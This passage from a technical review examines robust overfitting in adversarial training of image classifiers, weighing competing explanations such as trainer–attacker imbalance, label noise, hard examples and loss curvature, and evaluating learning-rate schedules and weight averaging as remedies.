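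Their explanation requires both an attack strong enough to put many non-robust features into the training images and a trainer able to fit them. At a small radius, the model already classifies nearly all the attacked training images correctly, so it has little left to memorise, and memorising it does little harm. At a very large radius, the trainer cannot fit what the attacker adds, even at the low learning rate. Overfitting is worst between these extremes, close to the standard radius of 8/255.

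Wei and colleagues saw milder overfitting at small radii, which matches the rising half of the curve. They explain it by the loss of features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, so both accounts fit the rising half. The falling half is more informative because it contradicts the simple view that a harder training task always means more overfitting.

Even so, a smaller fall at a large radius does not necessarily mean a better balance. A very strong attack can keep the model from learning useful robust features, as Wang and colleagues saw at 16/255, and a model that never becomes very robust has less robustness to lose. Judging the balance from the curve requires both the peak accuracy and the size of the fall.

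The claim that overfitting occurs when the trainer is "stronger" than the attacker also risks being circular. The two strengths have no common scale, and if overfitting is the only sign of a stronger trainer, no result could contradict the claim. For example, *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* gives the trainer and attacker different objectives and finds no robust overfitting. That result could count as evidence against the imbalance account, or equally as a change in attack strength that restored the balance. Robust training accuracy would be a reasonable independent measure. It passes 80% by epoch 200 in the standard run. With this measure, the account would predict late falls in robust test accuracy only where robust training accuracy climbs well above its plateau.

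### Some networks barely overfit

The outcome depends on more than the learning rate and the attack. Wang and colleagues trained four networks with plain PGD on CIFAR-10, and one of them hardly overfitted. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network | Best checkpoint (%) | Final checkpoint (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 51.94 | 45.87 | 6.07 |
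| PreActResNet-18 | 47.51 | 42.31 | 5.20 |
| VGG-16 | 44.19 | 39.66 | 4.53 |
| MobileNetV2 | 46.01 | 45.27 | 0.74 |

Under PGD-20, robustness also falls much more for VGG-16 (6.31 points) than for MobileNetV2 (0.89 points). MobileNetV2's best checkpoint is more robust than VGG-16's, so its smaller fall is not due to a lack of robustness to lose.

Wang and colleagues include VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 to show that their remedy works on other architectures, and they do not discuss the difference. Their account could accommodate it, because MobileNetV2 is a compact network designed for phones and may lack the capacity to fit the attacked images even with small steps. Its natural accuracy rose by only 0.82 points between its best and final checkpoints, compared with 3.21 for VGG-16, which is at least consistent with less fitting late in training. Robust accuracy on the training images would help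 check this, but they plot it only for PreActResNet-18. If capacity is the reason, a lower learning rate upsets the balance only in networks with enough capacity to fit the attacked images.

### The dispute over non-robust features

The objection that non-robust features are of little use outside classification rests on an experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. The paper trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 that contained only robust or only non-robust features, using four methods: ordinary classification, matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. It then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with the original images.

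The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. The classification results of Ilyas and colleagues correspond to 0.854 and 0.823, which is why the two kinds of feature had looked about equally useful. Similarly, attacks transferred well between different architectures trained to classify, but poorly between networks trained in different ways. The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

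None of this contradicts Wang and colleagues' reply that usefulness for classification is enough. They add that a falsely memorised feature is itself a shortcut. Yifei Wang and Yisen Wang co-wrote both papers, so this is not an exchange between opposing camps.

A second result in the same paper casts doubt on a report by Ilyas and colleagues that ordinary training on images with only robust features produces a robust model. Such a model had a robust accuracy of only 3.52% under AutoAttack at 4/255, half the standard radius. This result is more troublesome than the first because it weakens the idea that an image is a mixture of separable robust and non-robust features. Wang and colleagues use that idea when they say that the model relies on robust features during the plateau. The result does not undermine the plateau itself, since an adversarially trained model does resist many attacks, whatever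 it uses to do so.

### Why the plateau is not an equilibrium

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. Wang and colleagues treat the learning rate as part of the trainer's choice. On that view, the plateau at a learning rate of 0.1 is not a Nash equilibrium, because the trainer can reduce the training loss by lowering the rate. "Balance" here means that robust accuracy stays level, and nobody has proved anything stronger.

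Proofs exist for much simpler games. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, studied a linear classifier with weights w and labels y = ±1. Feature i has an average value of yμ<sub>i</sub> and is independent of the others once the label is known. It is non-robust if |μ<sub>i</sub>| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then push its average to zero or past it. The worst perturbation has a simple formula:

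$$\delta = -\,y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$$

Suppose μ<sub>i</sub> = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, and consider the class y = +1. If the weight on the feature is positive, the attack subtracts 0.02, so the feature's average becomes −0.01 and the best weight for the attacked data is negative. If the weight is negative, the attack adds 0.02, so the average becomes 0.03 and the best weight is positive again. The sign keeps flipping if the model and the attack take turns making their best response to each other. With enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, training then never converges.

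Yet the game has an equilibrium, and its unique classifier gives non-robust features no weight. In this equilibrium, the attack moves each non-robust feature's average exactly to zero instead of following the worst-case formula, so the trainer gains nothing by giving the feature positive or negative weight. Balcan and colleagues also showed that putting the formula for the worst attack into the loss and minimising the result directly can produce the same kind of robust classifier.

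They compared the two procedures on artificial data with one robust feature, which matched the label 70% of the time, and many weak non-robust ones. Alternating training reached 100% natural accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while direct minimisation reached 70% on both. On MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, they varied how many gradient steps the trainer took against each set of attacked images. With one step, the two procedures were about equally robust. With two steps, the robust accuracy of alternating training fell by about 10 points, and with three it fell by almost 20.

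Wang and colleagues regard this work as similar in spirit to their own, since in both cases the trainer does harm by fitting non-robust features in attacked data. But in the linear game the weights jump too far in each round, so a lower learning rate should presumably help. In robust overfitting, a lower rate triggers the problem, and the model ends up fitting the attacked training images very well. Balcan and colleagues also assume that both sides find their exact best response every time, which they acknowledge may not hold for gradient methods.

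Whether an equilibrium exists depends on the rules of the game. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria exist when the classifier and the attacker may both choose at random among strategies. Standard adversarial training produces a single fixed network, so this result gives no reason to think that its plateau is an approximate equilibrium. Pinot and colleagues showed in 2020 that no equilibrium exists when neither side randomises, but Balcan and colleagues point out that the attacker in that result does not perturb an image if it cannot change the classifier's answer.

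*AT-Field* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) models adversarial training as a game among the training examples rather than between trainer and attacker. It objects that the zero-sum proofs rest on assumptions, such as independent features, that deep networks do not satisfy. In its analysis, each example pulls the weights towards a lower loss on its own batch. Examples in the same batch share a loss, so gradient descent can make progress for all of them together. Two examples in different batches can pull in opposite directions if the network represents them almost identically but their labels differ, and the updates may then cycle. Attacks make this more common because they can cause the network to represent an image labelled "dog" much as it represents images of cats.

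Wang and colleagues derive the false mapping from the same kind of image, and such images may explain the plateau. At a high learning rate, the updates for the attacked dog and the nearby cats may keep undoing each other, while smaller steps let the trainer fit both. Xu and colleagues do not make this connection, and their proof covers only updates small enough for the loss to be roughly linear.

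As a remedy, they pair each attacked image with the most similar unaltered image and train on both in the same step. Adding this pairing to TDAT, a method that trains against a single-step attack, raised natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.25% to 83.07% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.33% to 48.58%, but required 20–50% more computation. Pairing images at random, or with the least similar image, did not improve on the baseline, which supports the idea that conflicts between similar images matter. But TDAT alone had the same AutoAttack accuracy at its best and last checkpoints, so there was no robust overfitting in this comparison for the pairing to prevent.

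## Other explanations of robust overfitting

According to the imbalance account, a lower learning rate lets the trainer fit attacked images that it could not fit before, and this fitting teaches the model a false mapping between classes. The experiments support the first claim well, but the evidence for the second is much weaker. Most rival explanations are compatible with the first claim but replace the second with a different cause. The proposed causes are the labels, particular training images, the loss of useful features, the size of network that real robustness requires, and the shape of the loss around the trained weights.

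### Labels that no longer fit the image

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) argues that attacking an image makes its label slightly wrong, because the attacked image keeps the label of the original. Suppose an attack changes a picture of a dog so that the right label would be "dog" with probability 0.9 and "cat" with probability 0.1, but the training program still labels it "dog" every time. If the same happens to every image, the effect is like mislabelling a tenth of a clean dataset.

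Their main theorem gives a minimum for the label noise p<sub>e</sub>, the share of examples whose assigned label differs from the true one. For N attacked images, with probability at least 1 − τ,

$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{a\,(1-q)\,\varepsilon}{2L}\;-\;\frac{b\,\varepsilon^2}{4}\;-\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2N}}$$

Here q is the quality of the original data, meaning the average true probability of the assigned label. L limits how fast the true probability of the label can change near an image, and a and b are the smallest and largest curvatures of that probability. The minimum grows with the radius while ε is small, and it is higher for ambiguous data. If every original label is certain (q = 1), the right-hand side is negative and the theorem gives no guarantee.

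It isn't obvious what the "true" label of an attacked image means. People still see a dog in a dog image altered by 8/255, so the true probabilities can't be the answers people would give. They could instead reflect which classes the image's patterns usually go with. In that case, this account is close to the false mapping, because the attacked dog image contains cat patterns but keeps the label "dog".

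Dong and colleagues attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using a classifier that was already robust, and then ran ordinary training on the fixed results. The new network clearly overfitted when the attack radius was 16/255. It did not overfit on unaltered images or on images with random Gaussian noise, even at 80/255, a noise level they chose to make the test error comparable. Overfitting therefore does not require an attacker that keeps responding to the model. This is compatible with the false mapping, which only requires misleading patterns in the images, but it suggests that "imbalance" should not be taken to mean a failure of the interaction between attacker and model.

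Label noise would also explain why robust accuracy falls while natural accuracy holds up. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) trained networks on partly mislabelled images, including a simplified version of MNIST. As the share of wrong labels grew, error under PGD rose sharply, while natural error grew much more slowly.

Label noise alone cannot explain why robust overfitting starts when the learning rate drops. The labels match the attacked images no better before the drop than after it, so something else must cause the trainer to start fitting the wrong labels. The imbalance account offers an explanation for this change, and the two accounts together explain more than either does alone.

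### Hard images and images the model has already learned

If label quality varies, some training images should contribute more to robust overfitting than others. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by difficulty, defined as average loss under attack over all epochs. They then trained an 18-layer network against PGD at 8/255 on subsets of only 10,000 images, with equal numbers from each class. Robust overfitting appeared with random images but not with the easiest ones. With the hardest images, training largely failed and the overfitting was more severe.

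They also tracked the loss in a run on the full training set. It fell fastest on the easiest tenth of the images early on, and on the harder groups late in training, while robust test error was rising. This timing is weak evidence that the harder images caused the rise, since the loss on the easy images was already low by then. The experiment with 10,000 images is more direct evidence, but the images in it differed in more than difficulty. The easiest images in each class look very alike, whereas the hardest are diverse and some are ambiguous or mislabelled.

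A theoretical result also links robust overfitting to the labels. It concerns a model's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. A model with a large constant can be easier to attack. At ICML 2025, Liu and colleagues proved that when the training loss on attacked images is low enough, the constant must exceed a certain level. That level rises with the attack radius and the difficulty of the data, and as the loss falls further. They define difficulty as the variance of the label given the image, which is close to what Dong and colleagues call low data quality. The result requires a low training loss, which fits the imbalance account, because at a high learning rate the trainer may never get the loss low enough.

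When Liu and colleagues started with the easiest images and added harder ones, the harder images improved robustness, but only with early stopping. Hard images seem to reduce robustness when the model fits them closely.

Another experiment seems to link robust overfitting to the opposite group of images. In *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained PreActResNet-18 in the standard way until epoch 100, then selected images whose loss under attack was below 1.5. The earlier method MLCAT also focuses on such small-loss images. Removing these images greatly reduced robust overfitting, but removing only their perturbations did not. Since the two runs differed only in whether the unaltered images were present, Yu and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from the normal data and not from the perturbations.

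That conclusion does not follow. Training on unattacked images gives the model no practice at resisting attacks, so robust accuracy could fall for that reason alone. Their own results support this explanation. In a related experiment, they varied the attack radius for small-loss images only. At 8/255, the final model had a natural accuracy of 83.87% and a robust accuracy of 41.42% under AutoAttack. At a radius of zero, natural accuracy rose to 86.71% and robust accuracy fell to 36.61%, as we'd expect when training becomes more like ordinary training. At 16/255, robust accuracy fell by only 2.87 points from the best checkpoint to the last, compared with 6.32 at 8/255. Perturbations on small-loss images can hardly be irrelevant to the outcome if varying them changes it this much.

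Yu and colleagues' explanation is more plausible than the experiment they base it on. They attribute robust overfitting to "non-effective" features, which are robust on the training images but not on the test images. Wang and colleagues define falsely memorised features in almost the same way, but a non-effective feature need not come from the attacker or belong to another class. It can arise whenever the model fits the training images much better than the test images, a gap that widens as training continues.

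To narrow this gap, Yu and colleagues distorted small-loss images with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of an image. They did this until small-loss images made up no more than a chosen share of each batch. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Maximum share of small-loss images | Best checkpoint (%) | Last checkpoint (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
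| 100% (no limit) | 47.77 | 41.61 | 6.16 |
| 60% | 48.48 | 44.44 | 4.04 |
| 20% | 45.18 | 43.29 | 1.89 |

Tighter limits reduced the fall, as expected, but the tightest also lowered the peak. Under PGD-20, the best checkpoint at 20% looked almost 4 points better than the one without a limit, so anyone relying on this weaker attack would have picked the wrong model as more robust.

### Features that several classes share

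A model can lose robustness by no longer using something helpful, as well as by memorising something harmful. Wei and colleagues propose that the model drops features that several classes share, such as wheels.

To measure how much a network relies on shared features, they examined its last layer, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of features. For each class, they averaged each feature's contribution over attacked test images. They then compared pairs of classes by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two classes use the same features in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. The sum of the positive similarities rose between epoch 70 and the best checkpoint and was much lower at the end of training.

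They trace the decline to the training labels, which put the whole probability on one class even though a wheel raises the score for "truck" as well as for "car". Early in training the wheel still helps, because it rules out the eight other classes. Once the loss is low, much of the remaining loss comes from the score for "truck", and training can reduce it by making the model rely less on wheels and more on features that only cars have. The best checkpoint classified one attacked image of a car correctly and responded to the whole car, including a wheel, while the last checkpoint misclassified it and responded mainly to the curve of the roof.

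The evidence is mostly a correlation between two curves. Wei and colleagues found that when the model learns from another network's probabilities instead of all-or-nothing labels, the decline in shared features almost disappears and robust overfitting is much milder. But softer labels also discourage close fitting in general, so we would expect the same improvement under almost any explanation. A more informative experiment would preserve the shared features while still letting the network fit the attacked images closely.

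*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* gives some reason to doubt this, because in its account the useful features survive but memorised noise overrides them under attack. It also found that one group of test images stayed robust from the best checkpoint to the last. Both effects could occur in one network. Either way, the harm begins when the trainer pushes the training loss very low. Wei and colleagues' explanation therefore adds to the imbalance account of when the harm begins, and conflicts with it only over what the model learns or loses.

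### Why memorising is easier than being robust

Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, argue that a network may memorise attacked images instead of learning to resist attacks in general because memorising can take a far smaller network. They consider N training points in D dimensions, divided into two well-separated classes, and assume that a network of moderate size can classify unaltered data correctly. They prove that about N × D extra parameters are enough to make this network robust on every training point as well. In the worst case, a network that is robust on new data must be exponentially large in D.

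One can picture the smaller solution as an ordinary classifier with a patch around each training image, within which every perturbed version of that image gets the right label. Outside the patches, it behaves like any ordinary classifier, so it is accurate on new images but easy to attack. Adversarial training tends to produce the same combination.

For CIFAR-10, N × D is about 154 million. PreActResNet-18 has only about 11 million weights and still fits nearly all its attacked training images, so real photographs must be easier to memorise than the theorem's worst case. The exponential requirement is also a worst case, so it doesn't prove that robust classification of photographs needs such a large network.

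Li and Li also proved that a two-layer convolutional network trained on structured artificial data passes through three stages and ends by memorising. This matters because a small memorising solution could exist without gradient descent finding it.

Their results explain the robust generalisation gap better than they explain robust overfitting. Network size stays the same during training, so it cannot explain why robust test accuracy peaks soon after the learning rate drops and then declines. But the theorem does support the imbalance account's assumption that a stronger trainer will use its strength to memorise, which is reasonable if memorising takes much less capacity than real robustness.

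### Curvature and the spread of the weights

Xu and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed alternative explanation in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*. They study how the weights move during training and how steeply the loss rises around them, without mentioning features.

Each training step uses a random batch of images, so the gradient is noisy. Repeating a run many times with the batches in a different order would produce a cloud of weights at epoch 120. The cloud has a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the weights vary in every direction.

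PAC-Bayesian theory provides an upper bound on the average test loss of such a cloud, which it calls the posterior, Q. The bound involves a second distribution of weights, the prior P, chosen without looking at the training data. For n training images and any β > 0, with probability at least 1 − τ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[L(w)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[\hat L(w)] \;+\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) \;+\; \frac{\beta M^2}{8n} \;+\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1}{\tau}$$

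L is the expected loss under attack on new images, L̂ is the average loss on the attacked training images, and M is the largest possible loss. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the posterior differs from the prior. Roughly, the bound is low if the weights fit the training data well without being tuned to it too precisely.

Two assumptions turn this general bound into one that Xu and Zhang can estimate. They assume that both clouds are Gaussian. They also assume that, near a reference point w̃, the training loss lies below a quadratic function plus a small remainder R. Together these give

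$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[\hat L(w)] \;\le\; \hat L(\tilde w) + g^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma) + R$$

where g is the gradient at the reference point, Δ is the distance from there to the centre of the cloud, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss.

The term ½Tr(HΣ) is the average loss added by the spread of the weights. With a single weight, a valley of curvature λ has the loss ½λ(w − μ)², so a weight with mean μ and variance σ² adds ½λσ² on average. If λ is 40 and σ² is 0.01, that is 0.2. The same spread adds more loss in a steeper valley. With many weights, the term is a sum of such products if H and Σ have the same principal directions.

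Xu and Zhang then work out the spread from the rule that updates the weights. Let η be the learning rate, κ the momentum (the fraction of the accumulated past steps that carries over, here 0.9), and γ<sub>i</sub> the variance of the gradient noise in direction i. Once training has settled at a given learning rate,

$$\sigma_i^2 \;=\; \frac{\eta}{1-\kappa}\cdot\frac{\gamma_i}{\lambda_i\left(2-\dfrac{\eta\lambda_i}{1+\kappa}\right)}, \qquad 0<\lambda_i<\frac{2(1+\kappa)}{\eta}$$

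The condition on the right matters most for robust overfitting. In a direction where the curvature exceeds the limit, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training cannot stay there. The limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001, so a high learning rate keeps training out of sharply curved regions. Xu and Zhang argue that low loss under attack can be found only in such regions. For small perturbations, the worst-case loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus ε times the size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, and the second term adds curvature in proportion to ε.

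On this account, robust overfitting happens in two steps. When the learning rate drops by a factor of 10, the curvature and gradient noise are at first unchanged, but the spread of the weights shrinks. ½Tr(HΣ) therefore falls roughly tenfold, which matches the jump in robust test accuracy, while the KL divergence grows only logarithmically. Training then moves into regions of higher curvature that it could not enter at the higher learning rate. Between epochs 100 and 150, the largest curvatures rose by a factor of 4 and the gradient noise by a factor of 2. The estimate of ½Tr(HΣ) grew again, and robust test error rose with it.

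These figures come from PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the standard schedule. At every epoch, Xu and Zhang used 128 batches to estimate the 20 largest curvatures and the gradient noise in the same directions. They calculated the spread from their formulas rather than measuring it. The formulas also require the noise to have the same principal directions as the curvature, which they found to be approximately true for adversarial training. In ordinary training, curvature rose after the first learning-rate drop but fell almost to zero after the second, which would help explain why it hardly overfits. The same general pattern appeared with a larger network, with TRADES and on other datasets, and it was milder when the learning rate dropped only once.

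The curvature measurements are valuable, but they are weaker evidence about robust test error than they seem. The term ½Tr(HΣ) comes from expanding the average training loss, and the measured training loss keeps falling throughout robust overfitting. Other parts of the training loss must therefore fall by more than this term rises. Only the KL divergence could then raise the whole bound, and Xu and Zhang estimate that its main part stays roughly constant after each drop. Their estimates omit the training loss at the reference point, so they track one rising part of a total that may well be falling.

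Curvature also matters less in the formula than in the explanation. Multiplying σ<sub>i</sub>² by λ<sub>i</sub> cancels most of the effect of λ<sub>i</sub>, which then matters only close to the limit. If the steepest direction has a curvature of 38 just after the first drop, quadrupling the curvature to 152 increases that direction's contribution by only half, while doubling the noise doubles it. Even with both changes, the contribution is at most a fifth of what it was before the drop.

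Xu and Zhang's experiment with batch size also conflicts with their main explanation. Larger batches greatly reduced the gradient noise and barely changed the curvature, so ½Tr(HΣ) should have been smaller and overfitting milder. Instead, robust accuracy fell further late in training. Xu and Zhang attribute this to the KL divergence, which grows as the cloud narrows, but they treat the KL divergence as secondary in their main explanation.

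Even so, the curvature limit gives the imbalance account something it needs, a measure of the trainer's strength that does not depend on overfitting. The limit, 2(1+κ)/η, is known before training begins and is the highest curvature of any region the trainer can occupy. It is compatible with a false mapping but does not require one.

### Where the predictions differ

The radius of the training attack is a limited test of these explanations. In the formulas of Dong and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Xu and Zhang, a larger radius generally makes the problem worse, whereas Wang and colleagues found that robust overfitting peaks near 10/255 and then declines. But the theorem of Liu and colleagues applies only if the training loss becomes very low, and label noise should do little harm to a network that cannot fit it. Since the trainer fits much less at a large radius, all three explanations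 can account for the decline by adopting the first claim of the imbalance account.

Training at a constant learning rate distinguishes better between the explanations. Wang and colleagues saw no robust overfitting in a run at a constant 0.1, but Dong and colleagues did see it when they trained Wide ResNets of several sizes at a fixed rate. In a fairly large network, robust test error fell, rose, and then fell again after 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized one it fell and then rose, and in a small one it only fell. So robust overfitting can occur without a drop in the learning rate. The two results are compatible if Dong and colleagues' rate was low enough for the networks to fit the training data closely, as 0.01 seems to have been on SVHN, or if the networks in the two studies differed enough in capacity.

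Training at several constant learning rates would test this. If the curvature limit is what matters, overfitting should get steadily worse from one run to the next as the rate is lowered, even though the rate never drops during a run. Under the label-noise account, a large network should also eventually recover, as networks do in ordinary training on mislabelled data. The false mapping gives no reason to expect a recovery, since the trainer would have to unlearn a pattern that lowers its loss.

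The sharpest apparent conflict is over which images to remove. Liu and colleagues avoided robust overfitting by training only on the easiest images, while Yu and colleagues reduced it by removing the images with the smallest loss. These findings are less opposed than they seem. A loss of 1.5 means that the correct class has a probability of only 22%, so small-loss images include many that the model still gets wrong. Liu and colleagues also averaged the loss over all of training, whereas Yu and colleagues used the current loss. An image can have a high average loss but a small loss late in training because the model has memorised it.

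If the program removes small-loss images batch by batch, as it did when distorting them with AugMix, it stops the model from fitting any image much beyond the threshold, including the hard ones. Both experiments would then work by preventing the model from memorising hard images. To test this, someone could compare the effects of removing two equal-sized groups at epoch 100, one easy on average and one hard on average, selected without using the current loss. If hard images cause robust overfitting, only removing the hard group should help. If images the model has already learned well cause it, removing the easy group should help more.

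## Learning-rate schedules that limit fitting

If a low learning rate lets the model memorise attacked images, the simplest remedy is to reduce the rate less. But robust test accuracy jumps when the rate first drops, and a run that stays at 0.1 misses this gain. A good schedule would keep the gain and avoid the decline that follows.

### Why lower the rate at all

At a high learning rate, the noise from random batches keeps the weights jumping around a good solution, and a lower rate lets them settle. *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (2026) ran a random search over schedules for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and found that constant rates reliably reduced the training error but stalled near 5%. A plain cosine decay stalled there too, so lowering the rate does not always help.

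The attack gives the weights another reason to jump around. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, studied a linear classifier that uses its whole training set at every step, which removes the batch noise. The worst attack of radius ε turns its loss into

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\left(1+e^{-y_i x_i^{\top}w+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\right)$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. That sum has a sharp corner wherever a weight is zero, and steps of a fixed size can keep landing on alternate sides of it. Without an attack, the loss eventually falls at every step, even if the steps are large. With one, Feng and Paudice constructed datasets on which the loss rises again infinitely often. However many steps one allows, there is a dataset on which the loss is still above a level that depends only on the radius. These are worst cases for a linear model, so they give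 little idea of what a constant rate costs in practice.

Rice and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 at a learning rate of 0.1 for 100 epochs, then lowered the rate once and trained for another 50. They measured error under PGD-10 attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Rate after the drop | Lowest robust test error (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49.3 |
| 0.03 | 47.8 |
| 0.01 | 46.7 |
| 0.008 | 46.1 |
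| 0.006 | 46.0 |

With a single set of weights, dropping the learning rate only to 0.05 instead of the usual 0.01 lowered peak robust accuracy by 2.6 points, while dropping it slightly below 0.01 raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Dropping the rate earlier, or starting from a rate other than 0.1, gave the same or lower accuracy. Robust overfitting still occurred in all these runs.

### A gradual decline instead of a sharp drop

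Rice and colleagues also compared the standard schedule with four smoother ones:

- multiple decay, which starts at 0.1 and subtracts 0.01 every 50 epochs, over 500 epochs;
- linear decay, which stays at 0.1 for 100 epochs, falls steadily to 0.01 over the next 50 and stays there for the last 50;
- cosine decay, which follows a cosine curve from 0.1 at the start to zero at epoch 200;
- a cyclic schedule, which rises from zero to 0.2 at epoch 80 and falls back to zero at epoch 200.

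Smoother schedules delayed robust overfitting but did not prevent it, and their best checkpoints were worse than the best one from a schedule with a single sharp drop. A likely reason is that a gradual decline reduces the noise in the updates slowly, so the model starts memorising training examples before the noise is low, whereas a sharp drop removes most of the noise before the model has memorised much. The cyclic schedule reached its best checkpoint near the end of training, but extending it to 300 epochs made both the best and the final checkpoints worse.

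Wang and colleagues found that cosine and linear declines in the learning rate improved the best checkpoint of their weight average (the running average of the model's weights). Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.89% with the standard schedule, 50.59% with a cosine decline and 50.67% with a linear one. Accuracy at the final checkpoint was still poor, at 44.08% with the cosine decline and 44.63% with the linear one, compared with 43.83% with the standard schedule.

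Rice and colleagues tested single networks with PGD-10 and chose the best checkpoint using the test set, while Wang and colleagues tested weight averages with AutoAttack and chose the checkpoint using validation images. The difference in attack probably doesn't explain their disagreement, because the gradual schedules also did better under PGD-20, at 55.97% and 56.21% compared with 55.05%.

The schedules themselves don't explain the difference either. The linear schedule of Wang and colleagues is the same as that of Rice and colleagues until epoch 150, after which it keeps falling to 0.001. That leaves weight averaging as the most likely reason. Wang and colleagues start averaging at epoch 105, when the learning rate is already 0.01 under a sharp schedule but still 0.091 under a linear one. Averaging can remove noise while the rate is still fairly high, so a slow decline no longer lowers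 peak accuracy. The gains are under a point, though, which is not much more than the sampling error of about half a point.

Gradual schedules eventually fail because the learning rate still becomes low. By about epoch 130, when severe overfitting began for Wang and colleagues, the cosine and linear schedules of Rice and colleagues had lowered the rate to about 0.027 and 0.046, respectively. This suggests stopping the decay before the rate reaches those values.

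### The small decay factor

Wang and colleagues limit fitting by keeping the sharp drops in the learning rate but making them much smaller. The table shows their results for a weight-averaged PreActResNet-18 trained with the plain adversarial training loss. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Decay factor d | Rate from epoch 100 | Rate from epoch 150 | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Final natural accuracy (%) |
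|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.077 | 0.059 | 50.80 | 50.75 | 81.27 |
| 1.5 | 0.067 | 0.044 | 50.81 | 50.58 | 82.39 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 50.38 | 46.95 | 85.38 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 49.89 | 43.83 | 84.94 |

The rates in the table assume that the factor d applies at both drops. Wang and colleagues do not state this directly, but they use "d = 10" for the standard schedule, which has two tenfold drops. Their results also fit this reading. If the second drop had stayed tenfold, the run with d = 1.3 would have spent its last 50 epochs at a rate of 0.0077. That should have caused clear overfitting, but robust accuracy hardly changed.

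The main benefit is at the end of training, where d = 1.5 is 6.75 points more robust than d = 10. The best checkpoints differ by less than a point, so someone who already uses early stopping gains much less. Natural accuracy is lower with a small d, by about 2.5 points at the end of training for d = 1.5 and 3.7 for d = 1.3.

Without weight averaging, a small drop in the learning rate did harm in the experiments of Rice and colleagues, where a rate of 0.05 corresponds to d = 2. Averaging helps because it reduces noise without requiring small steps. Suppose each step closes 10% of the distance between a weight and its best value and adds independent noise. Cutting the learning rate tenfold reduces the variance of the weight to about a tenth. Keeping the rate unchanged and averaging over roughly the last 1,000 updates, as Wang and colleagues do, reduces the variance of the average to about a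 hundredth. If the loss is so flat that each step closes only 0.1% of the distance, averaging only halves the variance. So in the steeper directions, where noise does the most harm to a given set of weights, averaging can replace a large drop in the learning rate while the steps remain too large for close fitting.

Other measurements suggest that a high learning rate restricts adversarial training even more than the curvature limit implies. When Feng and Paudice trained neural networks at a constant rate without batch noise, curvature in ordinary training rose to the limit and stayed near it. In adversarial training, it rose at first but then drifted far below the limit. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that curvature in language models also rises after the rate is lowered.

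The learning-rate drop can also be too small. Wang and colleagues consider the model with d = 1.3 underfitted, since restricting the trainer further lowered its natural accuracy at the end of training from 81.27% to 80.63%. Robust accuracy changed by only 0.1 points, so most of the evidence for underfitting comes from natural accuracy. In their full method, which adds a bootstrapped objective, they use a factor of 1.5 for PreActResNet-18 and 1.3 for the larger WideResNet-34-10. The right factor also depends on how hard the data are to fit, so they raise it to 4 when they train on images with patches pasted in from other images, which the model has more trouble fitting.

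### Less time at a low rate

Another option is to let the learning rate become low but end training soon afterwards. Rice and colleagues tried this with a single-step attack and a cyclic schedule of 50 epochs. The final robust error was 53.22%, close to the 53.7% of the best checkpoint from a standard 200-epoch run. But the final model was worse after too few epochs and overfitted after too many. The method is much like early stopping, except that one has to choose the stopping point in advance.

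Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, shortened adversarial training to 10 epochs by first training a network on unaltered images, then fine-tuning it on attacked ones. The learning rate starts low to preserve what the network has learned, rises for a few epochs, then falls quickly. To test the schedule's effect, they fine-tuned the same PreActResNet-18 six times, halving the rate at different intervals. With longer intervals, accuracy on attacked training images rose, while natural and robust test accuracy fell.

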